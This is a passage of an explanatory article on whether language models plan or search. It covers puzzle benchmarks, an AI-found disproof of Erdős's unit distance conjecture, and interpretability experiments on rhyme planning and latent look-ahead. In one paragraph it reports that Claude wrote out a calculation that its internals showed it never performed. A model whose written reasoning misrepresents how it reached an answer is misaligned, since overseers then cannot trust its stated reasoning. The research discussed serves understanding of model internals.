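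Blocksworld is a poor test of whether a model searches, because a simple rule solves the puzzles without search. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often followed such a rule, taking all the blocks down and then building the goal from scratch. This helps to explain how it beat the planners, which search by general methods that aren't specific to blocks. The best planner solved only 29 of the 45 puzzles within its limits on time and memory. The simple rule would have solved all 45, so beating the planners is, if anything, a sign that Gemini found a shortcut.

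Sokoban offers fewer shortcuts, because one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. This is some evidence that the model is weaker where search matters more, although it still solved a third of the problems.

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling". By planning they mean finding a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, by any method. In that sense they are right about the best models, at least when any valid plan is acceptable. They note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

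Kambhampati's group changed its description of the models when o1 appeared. Valmeekam and colleagues called the earlier models roughly "approximate retrievers" and wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". They guessed that its training resembled that of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with pieces of written reasoning in place of moves. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up from the group, credits o1 with abilities like those of "System 2", a psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. The group still complained that reasoning models are expensive and can't guarantee a correct plan, whereas a conventional planner solved all 600 puzzles in about a quarter of a second each. More recently, it has objected to how people interpret the written reasoning.

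### Search carried out in text

A model that writes out its reasoning can keep intermediate results in the text. On the three-block puzzle, it might write that B could go onto C at once, that A would then be underneath both, and that it would be better to start by moving C. Here the model proposes a move, states what would follow, rejects the move for that reason and proposes another. If its plan starts with C because of that passage, then the model has searched, and the search is readable in the text.

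Not all written reasoning is search. Kambhampati's group wrote prompts for *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) that work through the simple rule line by line, beginning with taking apart all the towers. A model that continued in the same way would write a great deal without ever comparing two moves. (Earlier models couldn't do even this dependably. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, prompts that demonstrate the reasoning didn't teach them a procedure that worked on larger problems.)

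The length of the reasoning is a poor guide too. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open model. It typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens when it solved a disguised puzzle, far more than for an ordinary one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote more on disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. The disguise changes only the names and adds no possible moves to search through, so at least some of the extra text must have had another use, such as working out what the strange words meant.

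The text may also have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to calling it a "reasoning trace" or "thinking trace". These names imply that the text resembles the steps a person would take and lets users see how the model works, an idea the group considers wrong and dangerous. Anthropic's researchers found a case that supports this concern. Claude wrote out a calculation for an easy question that it could answer almost instantly, but Josh Batson, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that their methods had revealed "no evidence at all" that the calculation had taken place inside the model.

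However, written steps can produce an answer without describing what goes on in the network. A page of long multiplication doesn't describe the neurons of the person who wrote it, but if someone alters a digit halfway through, the result comes out wrong. To be a search, the text has to affect the answer in this way, but it doesn't have to describe the network accurately.

The calculation in Batson's example probably had no such effect, because the model could answer without it. When a model can solve a problem only by writing first, the writing must help, but it might help only because extra tokens allow more computation, regardless of their content. Researchers could test whether the content matters by editing the text. In the three-block puzzle, they could replace the remark that A would be underneath both blocks with one that A would be free. If the model then began its plan by putting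 B on C, its stated prediction was helping to determine its choice.

### A disproof that nobody had written

A planner could have solved these puzzles in advance, but an open problem in mathematics has no known solution for a model to retrieve. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, since most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair includes two points. A finer grid can give more. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains that in a grid with a spacing of one fifth, each point away from the edges has twelve neighbours at distance 1, because 0² + 5² and 3² + 4² both equal 25.

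Erdős adjusted the spacing to the number of points and obtained *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts agreed for eighty years.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + *δ*</sup> pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number greater than zero. The model's proof gave no value for *δ*, but Sawin (2026) showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that *δ* can be 0.014.

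*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom, Sawin and six other mathematicians, gives a simplified proof along with their comments. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer number systems, which behave like grids in many dimensions, and projected the points onto the plane.

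Sawin explains why people could easily have missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to choose one richer system and let the grid grow. Every such system gives essentially Erdős's old bound, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. The model instead fixed the limit on the size of the numbers and increased the degree of the system, and with it the number of dimensions.

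The model can't have looked up this solution, because nobody had found it before. The chess tablebase also contains wins that no person knew, but a program had computed them all before play began. No earlier program had solved this problem, and what people had written about the conjecture mostly supported the opposite answer.

But mathematicians already knew how to build the infinite towers of number systems that the proof needs, and had used them for other purposes. One of the proof's main steps resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one.

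Approximate retrieval could therefore have supplied the ingredients of the proof, but it is much harder to believe that it supplied the proof itself. Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed a single number of a certain kind, and its exact size mattered. The new proof needs a rapidly growing supply of such numbers, enough to outweigh two other growing quantities. Changing the names in an old argument wouldn't produce that supply, and a version that was only roughly right would have failed.

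The remaining possibility is that the system followed heuristics. Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. For this proof, the first two might be to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. Both are rules of thumb that work on many problems, and a system could follow them without having worked out where they would lead. A third hint, to use number systems of increasing degree, is more specific, and Sawin thought an expert would probably still have had work to do after receiving it.

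### What the model wrote on the way

According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose reasoning model with nothing added to search through proof strategies. Any search must therefore have happened in its text or its internal activity. Arul Shankar, another of the mathematicians, reports that in its written reasoning the model runs quickly through a vast number of ideas, most of them attempts at a counterexample. When it reaches the crucial idea, in a paragraph that starts "Suppose optimistically that", it slows down and works out the details methodically. Proposing many ideas and pursuing the one that hasn't been ruled out looks very much like search.

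The model seems to have looked ahead when it built its towers from steps of degree three, although steps of degree two are slightly simpler to write down. Alon and colleagues aren't sure why it did this, but they found a line in its reasoning about possible "nuisances" with degree two that disappear with degree three. If that was the reason, the model chose degree three because of difficulties it expected later. The mathematicians managed perfectly well with degree two, which makes it less likely that the model copied the choice from a finished proof.

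Luck is a poor explanation of the result. OpenAI later tested its models on the problem with different amounts of computation, and Understanding AI reports that the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest token budget. A random guess wouldn't work that often, although each run may have gone through many bad ideas first. Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, also got GPT-5.5 to find a disproof with a small hint. Wood reasonably cautions that the published result doesn't show how often AI systems have produced supposed proofs that turned out to be wrong.

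Outsiders can't easily test how much the written attempts mattered. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI published only a "rewritten summary" of the reasoning, so other researchers can't delete a failed attempt from the original and see whether the model still finds the proof. Gowers sees no obvious sign that the model explores ideas less efficiently than people do, but he says a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step it writes.

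In October 2026 an internal Claude model found a surprisingly fast method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions on up to three variables each. Trying every choice takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. A great deal of computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the running time of any method must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The model found the core of the method without human input, using 14 million tokens of output, and the result has a computer-checked proof.

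In Anthropic's account of a project on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, an employee who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attack the Riemann hypothesis. The model generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 other instances of Claude, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks, and it found a new lower bound. The two sessions took 31 million tokens, and Claude used that text to search. It generated ideas, tested them and abandoned those that failed, though ordinary programs did part of the testing. But it isn't clear from the account how the network came up with each idea. It may have used a good heuristic or some look-ahead that it never wrote down.

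## Rhymes and other words chosen in advance

If a language model looks ahead without writing anything down, it must do so in its internal activity. Producing text one token at a time doesn't rule this out. People also speak one word at a time, and someone who tells a joke usually knows the punchline before starting.

Training a network to predict the next token favors representing later tokens too. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. The people who wrote the training text often chose an early word to suit a later one, so a network that can predict the later word will predict the early one better. A transformer can also reuse its representation of the later word, because when it processes a new token it can draw on its internal activity at all the earlier tokens.

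Kambhampati's group has argued that a system can't be reasoning in a principled way if it spends the same time on every token. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) accept that the argument extends to planning that a model doesn't write out, but they think language models could still plan in simpler ways, as people do when they speak. The chess network Leela does some look-ahead in a single pass, so a fixed amount of computation per token doesn't rule it out.

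### A carrot and a rabbit

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end with the right sound. A writer could improvise up to the last word and then look for one that rhymes and fits, or choose the last word first and write the line to suit it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used a replacement model, which imitates the network but is easier to interpret. It breaks the network's activity into 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable such as a word, a sound or an idea.

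The researchers traced "rabbit" back to the line break, which is a token of its own. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at that token, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected to find that Claude improvised the rhyme.

A trace through the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real network, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains a comparison. According to the trace, the "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like", through features that respond to comparisons. The researchers then suppressed both candidate words and injected "green", using a feature from another poem. This changed the ending when they did it at the line break,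 but not at any other token.

The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the mention of a meadow makes the colour fit. The injected word fit less naturally in other lines, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", which continued a poem about a bot named Claude.

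The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the replacement model missed the rest or because Claude sometimes doesn't plan the word in advance. Across all types of prompts, the method gave them a satisfying explanation about a quarter of the time, and they published successful cases, which they describe as existence proofs. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't check it.

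The evidence is for look-ahead, since a represented later word helped to choose the earlier ones. Having two endings ready isn't enough for search, which would also require working out what kind of line each ending leads to and comparing the results. Lindsey and colleagues don't report any such comparison.

### An accountant

Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a language model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that meets two conditions.

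1. The representation causes the model to output that word or idea, after at least one other token. They call this forward planning.
2. The representation also causes the model to output earlier words that prepare for it. They call this backward planning.

The second condition excludes many cases. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital is called, so "Austin" doesn't affect that choice.

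The simplest case that meets both conditions is a choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the largest model they traced, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", although "accountant" appears nowhere in the prompt. These features activate others that promote "an". Further features promote "a" and "an" equally, because the grammar calls for an article, so the "accountant" features lead the model to choose "an" before it writes the noun.

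The models were from Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", the more common article. The models with 4 and 8 billion got some of the "an" sentences right, and the model with 14 billion got more than 80% of them. In a similar task, there were five dogs and four left, so the model had to write that there "is" one. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction, but they didn't use the later word, "1", to choose the verb and wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

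To check that the features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in sentences that a model had got right, and the model then did worse on "an". When they multiplied the features by five in sentences that a model had got wrong, it did much better on "an". Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the original features made much difference to "a", which the models tended to choose anyway. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models responded too, so they seem to have the same mechanism in a less reliable form. Far fewer of these features were active when those models failed on "an".

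Hanna and Ameisen respond to two explanations that don't involve look-ahead. The first is that the feature for "accountant" might directly raise the probability of "an". When they froze all the other features to block indirect influence, the effect became much weaker, so part of it passes through the intermediate features. The second is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the model shows the same pattern.

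### Writing towards a rhyme, or finding one at the end

An article is only one word away from its noun, so Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a whole line by having the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels also counted.

The model usually produced a rhyme without planning the line. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it began the second line with little sign that it had chosen an ending. Towards the end, features representing the approaching end of a line became active. These directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it retrieved the sound of "stayed", and it finished with "where the shadows laid".

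Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the last word removed and the boost still on, a model was just as likely to supply the new rhyme after the original words as after the new ones. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did choose a short phrase to lead into the rhyme, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

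Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from Qwen-3, and reached a more positive conclusion. They averaged a model's activity at the end of first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference while the model read a new first line. This steered the model from one rhyme towards the other.

Given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards rhymes with "pain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain" instead. A reader who sees only "enduring sun and" will expect "rain", even without the first line. To test whether models do the same, Maar and colleagues hid the first line, removed the last word of the second and had the model finish it again. Every model produced a word with the intended sound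 more often than chance, and steered lines did about as well as ordinary ones. Steering also worked on questions, where pushing a model from the answer "eye" towards "heart" made it write "an" less often and "a" more often. They call planning that isn't written out a universal mechanism, though weaker in small models.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A model that prepares only the last few words would do better than chance on Maar and colleagues' test, and Hanna and Ameisen could still fairly say that it seldom plans far ahead. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which usually matter only near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's test may also have missed small effects, because the boost pushed the model towards the new rhyme whichever words came before.

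### Where the rhyme is stored

A changed rhyme is weaker evidence of planning than it first appears. Most of Maar and colleagues' models responded to steering at the last word of the first line but not at the line break. Changing the activity at "brick" may do little more than make the network treat the first line as if it had ended in "pain". A model that produced the second line without planning, and matched the first line's sound only at the last word, would also produce the new rhyme. The words leading up to the rhyme are therefore important evidence of whether the model planned it.

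*Where's the Plan?* examines activity at the line break in Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme far better from activity at the line break than from activity at the words that followed. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

The researchers then copied activity from a couplet with one rhyme into a couplet with another. In Gemma 3 27B, copying it at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. About halfway through this network's layers, the source of the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break, and five attention heads carry nearly all the information across. In the other models, copying at the line break had almost no effect, while copying at the last word often worked. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger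 than Gemma 3 27B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

The other models could still be planning, since they might use the first line to work out a suitable ending again at each word. Gemma 3 27B might store only a sound at the line break and choose the word later. The experiment used just five pairs of couplets, and it measured which rhyme the models produced, not whether the earlier words led up to it.

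Whether a network stores a sound or a word matters more than where it stores it. The sound is already in the first line, so a network that keeps it available may only be storing a requirement. The word "rabbit" isn't in the prompt about the carrot, so a network that represents it at the line break has also selected a word that meets the requirement.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* counts a feature as planning only if it promotes a particular later word and if suppressing it early changes the next word and something in between, and removes the later word. No feature met this standard, so the paper found no planning when Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for sounds such as "et", and others for compulsion (as in "had to grab"), combined to produce "habit" only when the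 model reached the last word.

The same small model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. The researchers could classify 24 of the first 60 tasks it solved, 13 as planning and 11 as improvising. In one task, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. It began with the word "digits" because it was about to sort them. When the researchers suppressed "sort", it started a different program, which never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

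An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it was heading for two different formulas at once, and it gave the right answer when the wrong formula was suppressed.

Some of these classifications look doubtful. The task behind that failure was to find a tetrahedral number, which counts the balls in a triangular pyramid and is given by *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) ÷ 6. The researchers traced the model's plan to write the "2" in this formula back to a feature on the word "find" in the request. At that word the model hadn't yet read what it was supposed to find, so the feature can hardly have been part of a plan for this formula. A feature can pass the test because the later text depends on it in some other way.

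### Paths with more than one solution

Rhymes are weak evidence about whether a model considers alternatives. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used a task closer to route planning. They trained small networks, built like the smallest version of GPT-3, on lists of connections between numbered points. The network had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. In one example, both 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2 are correct. The numbers mean nothing apart from their connections, so whether 11 is a good first step depends on where it leads.

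The researchers compressed the network's activity into a small set of codes. They then measured how closely the activity before the first output token was related to the network's state at later output tokens, using mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another.

In a second task, continuing sentences from an artificial grammar, the relation was strongest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. In the path task, it didn't fade steadily. For short paths, the early activity carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the network may work backwards from the goal, as a person might. How far ahead a network looks seems to depend on what its task requires.

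Each set of connections contained two correct paths and a decoy, which shared no intermediate points. When the network wrote one correct path, its early activity carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. With longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45 and the network's accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. Training a network to predict several tokens at once raised its accuracy on the longer paths to 85% and the ratio to 1.82.

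A network that searched would need to keep alternatives in this way. But the researchers measured activity without changing it, so they can't tell whether the network compared the two paths or used the second one at all. They also acknowledge that mutual information isn't a direct measure of planning.

### Newer models

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The open ones date from 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024 as Anthropic's lightweight model.

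In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, which is the closest thing to a test on a leading model of 2026. They trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. At the end of the couplet's first line, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

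The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model's activity at the line break. In one run, Opus then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", ending the line with the edited word instead of a rhyme for "grab it". The method worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

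The descriptions also contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which a description attributed a phrase about a white jacket to the text, which contained nothing like it. The successful edits are better evidence than the descriptions because they changed what the model wrote.

One couplet can't establish how often Opus 4.6 plans, and none of these studies covers the models that have since overtaken it. There are reasons to expect newer models to plan more. Planning increased with model size in the Qwen-3 family, and Maar and colleagues found more of it in models trained to follow instructions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to plan, because each prediction starts from the correct text. If the network fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway. A network that learns by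 reinforcement from its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so it may benefit more from planning. This is a guess about the effect of training, and it needs testing on the newer models.

### The same experiment on Block's machine

Block's machine could complete the carrot couplet by finding the entry for the first line and printing the stored reply, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If somebody changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that entry, the machine would print "mouse" instead. The stored word determines the last word of the line, so the machine might meet Hanna and Ameisen's first condition if representation is defined loosely.

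The machine fails the second condition. "Like" and "starving" would stay the same, because the machine never uses the last word to choose the earlier ones. The programmer may have thought of the rabbit first and written the line around it, but the machine doesn't repeat that process. A table built more like a text predictor, which stores a single next word for every possible text so far, would fail both conditions, because it wouldn't have looked up any later word when it printed "His".

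This comparison also separates the stronger results from the weaker ones. Opus 4.6's "ferocious mouse" differs by only one adjective from what the edited table would print, so that line is mainly evidence for the first condition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku ended its line with "habit" instead of "rabbit", it also dropped the simile, a change that editing one word in a table can't produce.

A very simple program could meet this definition, however. It might choose a rhyming animal from a list and then fetch a matching stored opening, such as "His hunger was like a starving" for "rabbit". The chosen word would cause both the ending and the words before it. So the definition excludes Block's machine but not every program that uses stored phrases. A network that meets it may have learned to lead up to "rabbit" from thousands of lines about rabbits.

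### From a word to a course of action

Picking a rhyme and writing a few words to reach it is much simpler than planning a trip. Hanna and Ameisen describe planning as reasoning about which actions a goal requires and in what order, but their two conditions are much weaker. The representation of "rabbit" is a target, not a prediction of what would follow if the line began one way or another. To plan the traveller's itinerary in the full sense, a model would have to foresee the clash on Saturday and reject the castle for Friday because of it.

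Still, in both cases the model's choice depends on its representation of something that comes later. Claude wrote "like" partly because it already represented "rabbit", which comes later in the text. The short distance isn't a problem for the comparison either, because the plan "Museum on Friday, island on Saturday, castle on Sunday" is only nine words long. Claude also had to come up with its own target, whereas a block-stacking puzzle states the goal in the prompt.

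This reply is enough to refute the claim that a system trained to predict the next word can only improvise, but it doesn't show that a model computes a plan like the itinerary. Claude needed only one target and a familiar way of leading up to it. The traveller's three outings compete for the same days, so the model has to account for what each choice rules out. The programming task with the digits is a little closer to the itinerary, since the model's first word depended on a method it was about to use. The path-finding task is closer still, but the evidence is only a correlation in small networks trained for that task.

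None of these experiments involved an itinerary. Finding "castle" in a model's activity before it wrote "museum" would show that the model represented its last stop in advance, but it could have got that stop from the rule about last open days. Researchers would learn more by finding activity that represents the museum and the island both needing Saturday, removing it, and seeing whether the model then sends the traveller to the castle on Friday.
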